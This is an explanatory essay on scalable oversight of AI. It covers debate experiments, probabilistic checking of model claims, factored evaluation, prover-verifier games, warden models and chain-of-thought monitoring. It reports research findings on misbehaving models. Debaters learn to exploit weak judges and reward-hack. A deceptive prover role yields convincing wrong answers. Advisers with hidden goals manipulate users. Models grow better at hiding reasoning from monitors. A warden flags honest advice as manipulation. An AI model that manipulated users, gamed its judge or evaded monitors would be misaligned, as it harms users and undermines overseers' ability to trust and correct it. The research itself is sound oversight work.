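Jiang and colleagues had two models try to settle their disagreement before the judge decided. The models were told to find the point on which they differed, and each could adopt the other's answer. On expert-level questions, weaker model judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. But the judge almost always accepts an answer both models agree on, so most of the improvement can come from the models rather than from better judging. The method also assumes that both models are trying to find the truth. If they agree on a wrong answer, the judge is unlikely to catch it.

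### Debaters that learn to win

In most of these experiments, researchers tell existing models to argue instead of training them to win, so the models have had no chance to learn a particular judge's weaknesses.

Some researchers have compared debaters of different strengths. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found that judges with more general ability did better in debates about common misconceptions, while the debaters' ability made little difference. In *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, models showed a judge small parts of an image and argued about what the image contained. As the models became more capable, the judge's accuracy fell under consultancy and stayed level under debate. But debate was barely more accurate than combining the judge's own guesses from randomly chosen parts of the image. Having an opponent may have protected the judge from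 being misled without giving it much new information.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a strong model on the verdicts of a fixed, weaker judge model. Carro and colleagues call it the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with standard training on AI feedback. Reward hacking is when a model scores well without doing what its developer wanted. They also cite another 2026 experiment in which training with a weak judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

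### When a few checks make the verdict worse

A small experiment in 2026 found that judges who could check some of the debaters' claims did worse than judges who could check none. It used 106 questions about three invented worlds. The two debaters, models with 70 billion parameters each, had a page-long description of the world in question. The judge could not see the description but could ask another model whether it supported a particular statement, and that model answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

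| Share of debates the dishonest side won | No questions | One question | Two questions | Five questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with 70 billion parameters | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| Judge with 8 billion parameters | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

Each figure comes from 318 debates. For the larger judge, a single question raised the dishonest side's wins from about 6 to about 28. The researcher then read the debates that the judges got right without questions but wrong with them, and found two common mistakes.

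The larger judge more often received a misleading answer about a true statement. In one debate, it asked whether a government had paid a fine "without dispute". The description mentioned the payment but not whether it was disputed, so the right reply was "not addressed". The model answering the judge's questions replied "no", which made the honest debater look unreliable. A better answering model would avoid many of these misleading answers.

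The smaller judge more often asked about a true but irrelevant statement from the dishonest debater. The answer was "yes", and the judge concluded that this debater was right overall. This mistake can happen even when the check is accurate. The engineer could make it by confirming one log entry and then accepting the other thirty-nine pages.

When the larger judge could ask 20 questions, the dishonest side won none of 39 debates. This is weak evidence that more checking solves the problem, because if the dishonest side had a 5% chance of winning each debate, it would still lose all 39 about one time in seven. The larger judge was also right 98% of the time when it could ask no questions, and the experiment did not test whether the correct answers were easy to recognise without a debate.

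### Persuasive arguments and good arguments

A judge's opinion of an argument may also poorly predict the judge's decision. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 moral and other contested questions, with a weaker model as the judge. The researchers first identified each debater's own position by asking it each question several times in different words.

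Debaters won more often when they defended their own position. But when GPT-5 compared arguments by the same model on both sides of a question, it rated those against the model's own position higher, especially for clarity and relevance. A high rating for clarity therefore did not mean that an argument would win, perhaps partly because different models judged the debates and rated the arguments.

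When the debaters took turns, the one who spoke second also had a significant advantage, because its last statement went unanswered. A judge swayed by this would probably not mention it, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did not mention the position of the stockings. The questions had no agreed answers, so the study cannot show whether any of these effects made judges less accurate.

### Why did the judges decide as they did?

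The experiments since 2025 differ in what judges could check and in how much researchers could learn about their reasons.

| Experiment | Judges | What judges could check | What the experiment recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | People with views on COVID-19 | Could question the models about their claims and sources | Verdict, confidence and a written justification |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | People without expert knowledge | Could question the model | Probability of each answer and confidence |
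| Carro and colleagues (2025) | A model | Only the arguments | Which side won |
| Elasky and colleagues | Five models | The full problem and solution | Written verdicts, with a review of whether the judge checked anything |
| Invented worlds | Two models | Up to 20 statements | Questions and verdicts, with a review of new mistakes |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | People without expert knowledge | Only the arguments | Verdict and confidence |

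*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) describes debates between pairs of model judges, in which one small model's accuracy rose by up to 32 points when it debated a stronger one. The software saved only the models' verdicts. It recorded answer A when it could not parse a model's first verdict, and kept the previous verdict when it could not parse a later one. Without the full replies, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the arguments and how much from replies the software could not parse.

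The human experiments show that people can become more confident without becoming more accurate, as they did after consultancies and online research, and that a judge's confidence after a debate is somewhat informative about whether the judge is right. They do not show whether a confident judge who cannot give a reason is less reliable than an equally confident judge who can. The written justifications that Rahman and colleagues collected could provide a first estimate of that difference if someone who had not seen the debates assessed them.

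A direct test could use software failures whose causes a company already knows. Two models would argue for different causes in front of engineers, and the decisive point would sometimes require knowledge that the engineers lack. The test would then have four steps:

1. Each engineer gives a verdict and a confidence rating, while the software logs every check the engineer runs.
2. The researchers remove the transcript and ask, without prior warning, what settled the matter.
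3. Another engineer, who has not seen the debate and does not know the right answer, reads only this reason and says whether it supports the verdict.
4. The researchers compare the accuracy of verdicts with and without an adequate reason, for the same failure and at the same level of confidence.

Step 2 should come as a surprise because engineers who expected to explain themselves might read the debate differently. The researchers should compare verdicts on the same failure because easy cases probably produce both better reasons and better verdicts. If verdicts with an adequate reason were right 75% of the time and the others 60%, the researchers would need about 150 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if each engineer judged several failures.

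The researchers could also test whether the reasons the engineers gave were what had convinced them, by showing new engineers the same debate without the passage that the earlier engineers had cited. If the new engineers were just as convinced, that passage probably was not what had convinced the earlier ones, even if it was a good reason to be convinced.

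## Can a series of small checks replace understanding?

Small checks can replace understanding if each one has a known chance of exposing a false claim and the person can carry it out reliably. Checks on some calculations and records meet both conditions, but checks on most arguments do not. A judge who checks a few convenient details may do worse than one who checks nothing, as some judges did in the experiment with invented worlds.

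### Evidence that grows with each passed check

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc) gives rules for reviewing a claim that the reviewer could not have worked out alone. The claim and any records it refers to stay fixed throughout the review.

1. The reviewer chooses a check and asks the model for the details it requires.
2. She carries out the check and rejects the claim if it fails.
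3. If the check passes, she raises a running score of the evidence.
4. She accepts the claim once the score reaches a threshold she set in advance.
5. If she runs out of rounds first, she rejects the claim.

She can also ask for clarification, which uses a round but adds nothing to the score. A rejection means only that the claim did not pass the review, so it may still be true.

The score starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄, where:

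q̄ = 1 − c × (1 − q)

Here q is the highest chance that a false claim passes when the reviewer does the check correctly, and c is the lowest chance that she does it correctly. The formula assumes the worst case, that every mistake lets a false claim pass. If q is 1/2 and she never makes mistakes, each passed check doubles the score.

To keep the false acceptance rate at or below δ, she sets the threshold at 1/δ, which is 20 for a rate of 5%. This works because the score for a false claim cannot rise on average, just as a gambler's money cannot in a fair game. A gambler who starts with £1 and stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin will have £1 on average, however long the game lasts. The gambler can therefore reach £20 at most one time in 20, because otherwise the average would be higher than £1.

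If a is the lowest chance that an honest model answers a question adequately, and n is the number of passes needed to reach the threshold, the two guarantees are:

P(accept a false claim) ≤ δ

P(accept a true claim) ≥ (a × c)ⁿ

The limit on false acceptance holds whatever strategy the model uses, even if it adapts its answers to earlier questions. The guarantee for true claims requires an honest model and enough rounds for n checks. This version also assumes that a and c are the same in every round, which the general proof does not require.

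The theorems take q, c and a as given, so anyone applying them has to supply all three. The structure of the task may determine q, as it does for some randomised tests and for proof checkers. It is harder to establish c and a because they must hold at every point in the review. For example, c must hold even if the model gives accurate answers in a confusing layout that makes reviewers more likely to make mistakes. An average success rate across many reviewers would not show that c holds at every point.

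When the reviewer asks a question because something looks suspicious, the question's q is usually unknown. She can still ask such questions if she also makes a random check with a fixed probability in each round, but she can count only the evidence that the random checks guarantee.

### Checking a matrix product

A matrix is a table of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. A test that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977 checks a claimed answer with about three million.

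Suppose a model outputs C as the product of matrices A and B. The reviewer picks a random list t of 0s and 1s, with one entry for each column of C. She multiplies B by t, multiplies A by the result, and compares the final result with C × t. If C is correct, the two are always equal.

In this invented example, the rows of A are (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the rows of B are (2, 0) and (1, 3). The model gives the rows of C as (4, 6) and (10, 13), but the last number should be 12.

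| Random list t | A × (B × t) | C × t | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Pass |
| 1, 0 | 4, 10 | 4, 10 | Pass |
| 0, 1 | 6, 12 | 6, 13 | Fail |
| 1, 1 | 10, 22 | 10, 23 | Fail |

Two of the four lists expose the error. For any wrong product, at least half of the possible lists do so. If a list hides the error, switching the 0 or 1 that multiplies a wrong number changes one side of the comparison by a different amount from the other, so the new list exposes the error. Five tests with fresh lists therefore all miss a wrong product with a probability of at most:

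(1/2)⁵ = 1/32 ≈ 3.1%

This assumes that the reviewer makes no mistakes. If she does each test properly 98% of the time, q̄ is 0.51 and the limit after five tests rises to about 3.5%. A true product passes all five at least 0.98⁵ ≈ 90% of the time, provided the model always answers adequately. Each further test makes her less likely to accept a false product, but also less likely to accept a true one.

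| Number of tests | Highest chance of accepting a wrong product | Lowest chance of accepting a right one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 98% |
| 3 | 13% | 94% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.12% | 82% |
| 20 | 0.00014% | 67% |

If she wants to accept at most 5% of wrong products and reject at most 10% of right ones, these formulas guarantee both limits only if she runs exactly five tests. The guarantee also applies only to a single review. If the model submits ten wrong products and each has a 3.5% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one is accepted is about 30%.

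Zhang and colleagues compared five such tests with multiplying two 20-by-20 matrices in full. They assumed that a person would do the full multiplication correctly about 94% of the time, so the false acceptance rate could be as high as 6.2%, above their target of 5%. With the five tests, it could be at most 3.3%. But when they assumed the full multiplication was half as difficult, it met both targets too.

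Nobody has measured these reliability figures in people. In the paper's simulations, one AI model questioned another about its answers, with no human verifiers. On 198 difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 7 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 47 wrong initial answers without a revision, and 101 of its 151 right ones. On 513 harder questions, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones, so its approval was no sign that an answer was right. Another pair of models did better on the harder questions, accepting 37% of wrong answers and 73% of right ones. The verifying models did not have to use checks with a known q or apply a threshold for the evidence, so the simulations don't test the guarantees.

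### Errors that appear in only one place

Suppose a model writes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The claim is true only if the schedule meets 20 requirements. For example, no speaker can have two sessions at the same time. If the schedule violates exactly one requirement, checking one at random has only a 1 in 20 chance of finding the conflict.

If the organiser does each check correctly 98% of the time, she needs 60 passed random checks to bring the false acceptance rate below 5%. The guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule then falls to about 30%. She would do better to go through the list once, because she would then miss the conflict at most 2% of the time and accept a good schedule at least 67% of the time. In the paper's example, with 100 requirements and 90% reliability, random checking takes 332 passed checks.

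The number of checks needed depends on how widely the signs of an error are spread. The figures below assume the reviewer makes no mistakes and wants a false acceptance rate of at most 5%.

| Share of possible checks that a false claim fails | Random checks needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Freivalds' test belongs in the top row even when only one number in the product is wrong, because the test combines many numbers, so at least half of the possible lists reveal the error. An argument with 1,000 steps and one hidden flaw belongs in the bottom row unless someone finds a similar way to make the flaw show up in many of the possible checks.

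Sometimes a reviewer can settle for evidence that most of an output is correct, which a small random sample can provide. Suppose a model has copied 10,000 customer records. If 59 randomly chosen records are all correct, that is good evidence that no more than 5% of the 10,000 are wrong, though it cannot show that every record is right.

The engineer who approved a forty-page analysis of a payment failure could check some of its log entries. But most of them could be accurate even if the database didn't cause the failure, so finding ten correct entries would give her little evidence for the conclusion. Reproducing the failure is a better check because the result bears directly on the cause. Fok and Weld likewise judge explanations by whether they help the reader verify the answer, not just some of the details around it.

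### Judgements without a suitable check

For many judgements, nobody can list requirements that a wrong answer would violate. Zhang and colleagues say their guarantees do not cover contested judgements, creative work or people's preferences. The guarantees also exclude claims about how a program behaves on every possible input.

Suppose a model advises a laboratory to drop one line of research and start another. An overseer can check the costs and earlier results that the model cites. But the advice also depends on research taste, a sense of which problems are worth working on, so it can be bad even if every cited fact is correct. For example, the model might give too much weight to a promising early result.

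Strategy has the same difficulty, and the outcome may come too late to help with the decision. A company that enters a new market on a model's advice may wait years for the result, which could also depend on luck or a competitor's mistake. In ethics, people may disagree about what would make an answer wrong. An overseer can check whether a proposed policy would save money, but she still has to judge whether the savings justify the harm to the people who lose a service.

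Even a suitable check covers only the claim as written. An organiser can correctly compare a schedule with the speakers' recorded availability and still miss a conflict if a record is out of date.

### Giving each judge one step

Another approach, called factored evaluation, is to divide an argument among several people so that none of them has to understand all of it. William Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation Ought (2020) tested it with arguments about film reviews.

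An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was either at least 90% likely to be right or at least 90% likely to be wrong. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations that might undermine each step of the argument. Each judge then saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

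The researchers analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the most favourable way of combining the judges' estimates, the method accepted 10 of the true claims and 1 of the false ones, but the researchers had found that way after seeing the results. With another reasonable choice, the method accepted 9 of the false claims and rejected 12 of the true ones. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, which made the combined verdict unreliable.

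In 8 of those 9 false acceptances, the judges had overlooked missing evidence. In one case, the argument was that a film was about high-school activists, and the evidence quoted was the reviewer's references to "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of whom had finished college, but the evidence for this was scattered across the review, so no short quotation could easily correct the impression.

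Each judge had a small task, but nobody knew how likely any judge was to expose a false claim. The steps were also harder than they looked, because a judge had to decide whether something important was missing. Ought suggested allowing rebuttals in the experts' own words and dividing the arguments further. That might help, though smaller steps would also give each judge less context for noticing omissions.

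### Critiques and legible solutions

A model can make checking easier by pointing to a possible error. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. If a critique states that a summary gives the wrong date, the reader can look up the date without trusting the critic.

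A critic is less helpful when it finds nothing, because the reader then has to know how often it misses errors. The same paper suggests that models may detect flaws that they don't describe in a critique. A company could estimate the miss rate by planting errors, as it could for a debate.

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this for school mathematics in *Prover-verifier games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They also trained a larger model in two roles, rewarding it in one for correct solutions that the verifier accepted and in the other for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. They then trained the verifier on solutions from both roles.

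As training went on, people with little time became better at judging solutions from the helpful role but worse at judging those from the deceptive role, so the same process also produced more convincing wrong answers. The extra requirement also reduced accuracy, since a model trained only to get the right answer solved more problems. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem and receives no further training. The other, a translator, learns to rewrite the solution in a form that a verifier can check. In experiments, this improved legibility without reducing accuracy, but the improvement was qualitative, and the paper leaves studies with human readers to future work. It also suggests that part of the original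 loss may have occurred because the model had no chance to reason before writing its solution.

A related method from 2025, Self-Proving Models, trains a model to convince a fixed, hand-specified verifier. Zhang and colleagues explain that the protection against wrong answers applies to any model that tries to convince the verifier, while the success rate on right answers is an average over a set of problems. A fixed verifier doesn't depend on training examples, which may not cover a new trick, but someone must first know how to write a sound verifier for the task.

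### A second model that warns the user

When no such verifier exists, another model could watch the conversation and warn the user about manipulation. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 people. Each person made four decisions with an AI adviser: which candidate to hire, which fund to invest in, which business plan to present and which files to share with a coding agent. In two of these, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as selling a high-fee fund.

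Half of the design included a second model, the warden, which read the conversation but not the adviser's private reasoning. After each of the adviser's messages, the warden could send the user a private warning, but it could not block or change the messages.

| Decision | Drop in the manipulative adviser's success rate with a warden |
|---|---|
| Investment | 45 points |
| File access | 39 points |
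| Business plan | 38 points |
| Hiring | 19 points (could be chance) |

Overall, manipulative advisers succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The warden was an older and weaker model than the adviser. In simulations where models played the users, a strong warden was only slightly better than a weak one. Manipulative advisers succeeded 10.8% of the time with the strong warden and 13.5% with the weak one.

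The warnings also made people more cautious about honest advice. Users with honest advisers made the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often when they had a warden. In the hiring task, the warden sometimes treated an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the user. Some of this caution was harmless, since people who refused to share a whole folder often offered the relevant files instead.

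Even a small effect on honest conversations matters if manipulation is rare. Suppose 1,000 people each consult an adviser, and 10 of the advisers are manipulative. At the rates in the experiment, the warden would prevent about 3 or 4 bad decisions and cause about 85 people to miss the appropriate decision. The prevented bad decisions would outnumber the missed appropriate ones only if more than about one conversation in five were manipulative. A company might still want the warden if one bad decision could do far more harm than many overcautious ones.

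### Who checks the warden?

Users rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5. That trust is reasonable if they know how often its warnings are right, but otherwise they have only moved their trust from one model to another. The warden could be biased, for instance by rating some groups of people or political values as more suspicious than others. It might also learn to give persuasive warnings if developers trained it on users' approval.

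A warning from the warden can lead to a check, but it is not a check in the sense used here, because the warden responds to the conversation and may be wrong about the claim. If the warden warns that the recommended fund charges a high fee, the investor can compare the fees directly. A warning that the adviser seems manipulative gives her much less to test.

The experiment doesn't show how much users relied on the content of the warnings, since just having a warden may have made them more careful. In the simulations, an instruction to be sceptical worked about as well as some wardens, though several did better. The researchers did not train the adviser to avoid the warden's suspicion, and an adviser trained to do so might do better.

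Making the checker stricter can just replace false acceptances with false rejections. Li and colleagues tested a jury of AI models that rarely labelled incorrect security analyses as incorrect. On one model's analyses, the jury was right 42% of the time, less than the 53% it would have scored by always answering "correct". When the researchers required the jury to quote evidence from the code for each condition of an attack, it labelled almost no analysis correct.

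A third model could check the warden, but then someone would have to check the third model. The company can stop this regress by testing the warden on conversations it already knows to be honest or manipulative, and measuring how often the warden flags honest ones and misses manipulative ones. The manipulative conversations would need to resemble what users will face, and the company would need to repeat the test whenever it changed the warden or the adviser.

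### Reading a model's reasoning as a check

An overseer can also look for mistakes or bad intentions in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Companies now often have another model do this. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), a report for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tracked how well such monitoring might work in new models. It found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

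According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), recent models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what they write when asked to. Tests with explicit instructions show that models can do this, but not how often they do it in ordinary work.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) similarly found that improvements in a model's initial training increase how much it can work out without writing its reasoning down, while later training can increase its control over the reasoning it does write. OpenAI considers its measures of both abilities imperfect, but expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

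A monitor may succeed without help from the written reasoning. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues gave models hints that appealed to an authority and asked a monitor to identify which answers the hints had changed. The monitor identified them correctly on a small set of cases, but a simple rule that used only the final answers did just as well.

Reading a model's reasoning can still expose problems, and if the model admits to taking a shortcut, the overseer has something specific to investigate. Finding no problems is weaker evidence that the output is good. Suppose the written reasoning reveals 90 of 100 bad outputs from one model but only 50 of 100 from its successor. An equally careful reader would let through five times as many bad outputs from the successor, and she couldn't tell from the reasoning that the rate had changed.

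## Does it help to require overseers to give reasons?

Many of the judgements overseers make have no suitable check, and where one exists, an overseer can skip it without anyone noticing. An organisation could therefore count an approval only if the overseer records reasons that another person can assess. Experiments suggest that writing down a reason helps only a little by itself. The benefit depends more on who will read the reason, whether the overseer knew that before starting, and whether the reason includes something the reader can test.

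### Three versions of the rule

The rule can require the overseer to give any reason, to give a reason she did not take from the model, or to name a check she carried out and a finding that would reverse her decision. The table shows how the engineer who approved a forty-page analysis of a payment failure might comply with each version.

| What the rule asks for | What the engineer might write | How she could comply and still be wrong |
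|---|---|---|
| Any reason | The database stopped accepting connections before the first network alarm | She copies the sentence from page 12 |
| Her own reason | We saw the same symptoms in March, and the database was the cause | She remembers only the cases that fit a conclusion she has already accepted |
| A check and a reversal condition | The failure occurs with the database fault and not without it. If it also occurred without it, I would reject the analysis | Her test would have had the same result whatever the cause |

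Requiring overseers to give a reason, whatever its source, would have changed little in Anthropic's trial, where most analysts justified their decisions with the agent's arguments. Requiring an overseer to give her own reason is harder to enforce, because people often don't know where a reason came from. It can also exclude good reasons that came from the AI. For example, if the times on page 12 are right, they are better evidence than a vague memory of March.

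The reversal condition comes from Lumbroso, who proposes that every consequential choice in delegated work should carry the condition that would have reversed it, in a form that a third party can test. The paper's suggested record contains the options, the recommendation, the rationale, the confidence, and a "falsifier", which is the condition that would change the decision. In its example, a team chooses a login method for a mobile app and would switch to another if a security review required the team to be able to cut off a user's access at the next request. A reader of this record can predict that such a requirement would reverse the choice and that a new colour scheme would not.

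A falsifier should state what would show that a decision was wrong, but people easily write something else. When Lumbroso audited ten falsifiers written in real work, all ten instead gave the consequences of being wrong, such as a week of extra work. Even when accurate, these don't tell a reader what evidence to look for.

Lumbroso also proposes a test of whether such records give the real reasons for a decision. A second reader sees only the record and predicts whether a certain change to the task would change the decision. Researchers then give the same model the original task again, once with the change and once without it, and compare its choices with the prediction. Nobody has run this test yet. It works only for decisions made by a model, since a company can't wipe an engineer's memory and ask her again. For a human overseer, the reversal condition is mainly useful because a colleague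 can look for the finding it describes.

### When people expect to explain themselves

Psychologists have studied for decades how accountability, the expectation of having to justify oneself, affects judgement. Lerner and Tetlock's (1999) review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, found that it could reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. Accountability was most likely to produce careful, self-critical thought when people learned of it before they formed an opinion and did not know their audience's views. The audience also had to be well informed, care about accuracy, be more interested in how people decided than in a particular outcome, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

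Tetlock showed in 1983 that it matters when people learn they must give reasons. Participants read evidence from a murder case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Normally, the evidence they read first had too much influence on their verdicts. This effect disappeared among people who knew before reading that they would have to justify their verdict, but not among people who found out afterwards. An engineer who sees a form asking for reasons only after clicking "approve" is in a similar position to the second group.

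*Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability*, a 1989 experiment by Tetlock and two colleagues, found support for three predictions about what people do when they have to answer to someone. The first was that people who know the audience's views and have no earlier position to defend would move towards those views. The second was that people who don't know the audience's views would think more flexibly and anticipate objections. The third was that people who have already committed themselves would put most of their effort into defending their position.

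Each of these has a counterpart in oversight. An engineer whose manager wants the service back by noon knows which answer the manager would prefer. If an engineer has already told the team that the database is at fault, they have a reason to defend that diagnosis. In a 2017 interview with Government Executive, Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement and that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms" do.

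Accountability can also change what people write without changing what they think. The US National Academies say that intelligence analysts' public statements may shift towards a superior's views while their private opinions stay the same. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

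More effort does not help if people spend it on the wrong material. In another experiment by Tetlock, with Boettger, participants predicted students' grades from a few useful facts mixed with irrelevant ones. The irrelevant facts made their predictions less extreme, and the effect was stronger among participants who expected to have to justify their predictions. These participants seem to have tried harder to use everything they were given. A conscientious reviewer of a forty-page analysis may make the same mistake by feeling obliged to give every page some weight.

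Whether giving reasons helps also depends on the task. In three studies, *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) compared people who had to justify how they reached their judgements with people who answered for their results. Justifying the process consistently improved judgement on simple tasks, where each piece of evidence counts separately, but this advantage did not extend to more complex tasks, where the meaning of one piece depends on the others. Diagnosing a software failure is often complex in this way. For example, a slow database may be normal during a nightly backup but an important clue at any other time.

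### Reasons that another person can use

Several experiments with crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, are closer to a reviewer's daily work. McDonnell and colleagues (2016) collected about 10,000 judgements of whether a web page was relevant to a search. Some workers had to paste a short passage from the page that supported their rating. Those workers gave more reliable ratings than the others, and the requirement added almost no time once they had some experience with the task.

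This is the best evidence that even a small requirement to give reasons can help. But the reason here was a pasted passage, so workers had to look at the page, and anyone who read the passage could see whether it supported the rating. The pages also weren't written to influence the rating. If a model wrote a page to win approval, the sentence easiest to quote might be the most misleading one.

MicroTalk, a system built by Drapeau and colleagues (2016), asked some workers to justify their answers and showed those arguments to others who disagreed. The task was to decide what a sentence implies about a person, such as whether they lived in a certain place. Reading a counterargument and reconsidering made individual workers 20% more accurate. This matters most when the majority is wrong, because adding more votes then only makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

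Chen and colleagues (2019) let pairs of workers argue in real time and respond to each other's points. On the same kind of task, average accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for earlier systems that showed people only a general argument. In a word game with many possible answers, it rose from 66.7% to 98.8%.

These gains came from people who examined one another's reasons. The workers had answered separately before they argued, so a worker with the right answer often met one with the wrong answer. Two engineers who have read the same analysis may already agree. The workers could also recognise the right answer once someone pointed out the relevant words. Reviewers can't always do this with an analysis by a model that is better at the task than they are.

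### Deciding before seeing the advice

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* divides remedies for overreliance into those meant to help people understand the system and its reliability, such as explanations or statements of confidence, and those meant to make people weigh the evidence themselves. Asking overseers for a reason that does not come from the model belongs in the second group, and the simplest way to get such a reason is to ask for it before the model answers.

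Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs, which they call cognitive forcing, with 199 people. Participants had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, and a simulated AI system sometimes gave them bad advice. In one design they chose an ingredient before they saw the advice and could then change their choice. In another they had to wait for the advice, and in the third they saw it only if they asked. Taken together, the designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing people the advice and an explanation.

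The designs reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it, and participants gave the lowest ratings to the ones that reduced it the most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. A company that chose its review software by asking engineers which version they liked would probably reject the more protective one.

Deciding first may protect people less against an agent that can argue, since many analysts in Anthropic's trial switched sides even after taking one.

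In an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025) with 308 people, explanations made participants rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Lumbroso takes this as evidence that people need something they can check. But according to *Is That Clear?* (2026), the same research found that explanations and sources can make people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

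*Is That Clear?* also cites evidence that people get better at spotting flawed claims when a system asks them questions designed to make them reason about an answer. A review form could do the same by asking "What else could have caused this failure?", which requires more thought than "Reason for approval". None of these experiments compared approvals of the same model's work with and without a required written reason, so the case for requiring reasons in AI oversight still rests on indirect evidence.

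### When giving reasons makes judgement worse

Skilled people are sometimes right without being able to say why, and requiring them to give reasons could lead them to replace a good judgement with one that is easier to defend. This is the most serious objection to the rule, and some experiments support it.

Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked 49 students to taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts at the magazine *Consumer Reports* had already ranked. Before rating them, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Ratings correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.55 on average for students who gave no reasons and 0.11 for those who did. In a second experiment, students who analysed their reasons chose university courses less in line with expert opinion.

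Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people write down the reasons that are easiest to put into words and then adjust their opinion to match. Someone explaining her opinion of a jam may write that it is lumpy and start to dislike it, although the lumps hardly affected her enjoyment. An engineer who has to justify an approval may likewise focus on what is easy to describe, such as a neat sequence of times in a log, and forget that the whole pattern looked wrong to her.

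Describing a face can also make people worse at recognising it. In 1990, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler found that people who had described a bank robber's face were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up later. Many laboratories repeated the experiment in 2014 and confirmed the effect, but its size depended heavily on timing. The drop was 4 points if people wrote the description straight after watching the robbery and 16 points if they wrote it 20 minutes later.

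Jams and faces are unusual cases because people normally judge them without reasoning step by step. A taster also has no hidden fact about a jam to look up, and expert opinion is a doubtful standard for what someone should enjoy. In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein described a better example for oversight, a study of nurses who cared for premature babies. The nurses could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they could not explain how. If a rule had required ignoring them until they had an explanation, babies would have died.

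The same study partly answers the objection. By asking the nurses about particular babies, researchers identified many of the signs the nurses had noticed. Some of these signs were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. So the nurses did have reasons that other people could use, but finding them took skilled questioning, and a blank box on a form would not have been enough.

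Kahneman and Klein agreed that such intuitions should be trusted only if the situation contains regular patterns and the person has had the chance to learn them, which requires prompt and clear feedback. The nurses met both conditions, since a blood test soon showed whether they were right. Many overseers meet neither, because they seldom learn which approvals were mistakes, and a new version of the model can change the patterns they have learned.

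Asking the engineer what she tested avoids part of the problem with asking what convinced her. She would have to examine her own mind to say what convinced her, and the experiments on choice blindness show that people do this unreliably. She only has to remember what she did to say what she tested, and others can check her answer against the computer's logs.

### Unexplained doubt and unexplained approval

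An organisation can let an overseer stop or delay an action because something seems wrong, without asking her for a reason, but still require a reason before she approves one. The nurses' intuition was a warning of this kind. It led to closer attention and more tests, and usually did little harm if a nurse was wrong.

Suppose that holding a repair for a day costs £2,000 and that carrying out a wrong repair costs £100,000. If the extra day would reveal the mistake, it pays to wait whenever the chance that the repair is wrong exceeds:

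2,000 / 100,000 = 2%

If an engineer's unease raises her estimate of the chance that a repair is wrong from 1% to 4%, she should hold the repair even though she is still 96% sure it is right, because she would need to be more than 98% sure to approve it straight away. A vague feeling can reasonably raise her doubt from 1% to 4%, but it is much less likely to justify the last few percentage points of confidence she needs before approving.

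Whether an overseer should be able to refuse without giving reasons depends on the harm a refusal could do. If the payment service is down and losing £50,000 an hour, holding the repair is riskier than approving it. Unexplained refusals can also be unfair. A loan officer who turns down certain applicants because they "seem wrong" harms them, and nobody can examine the decision. In such cases, the organisation should let the doubt trigger a second review and ask for reasons before the refusal becomes final.

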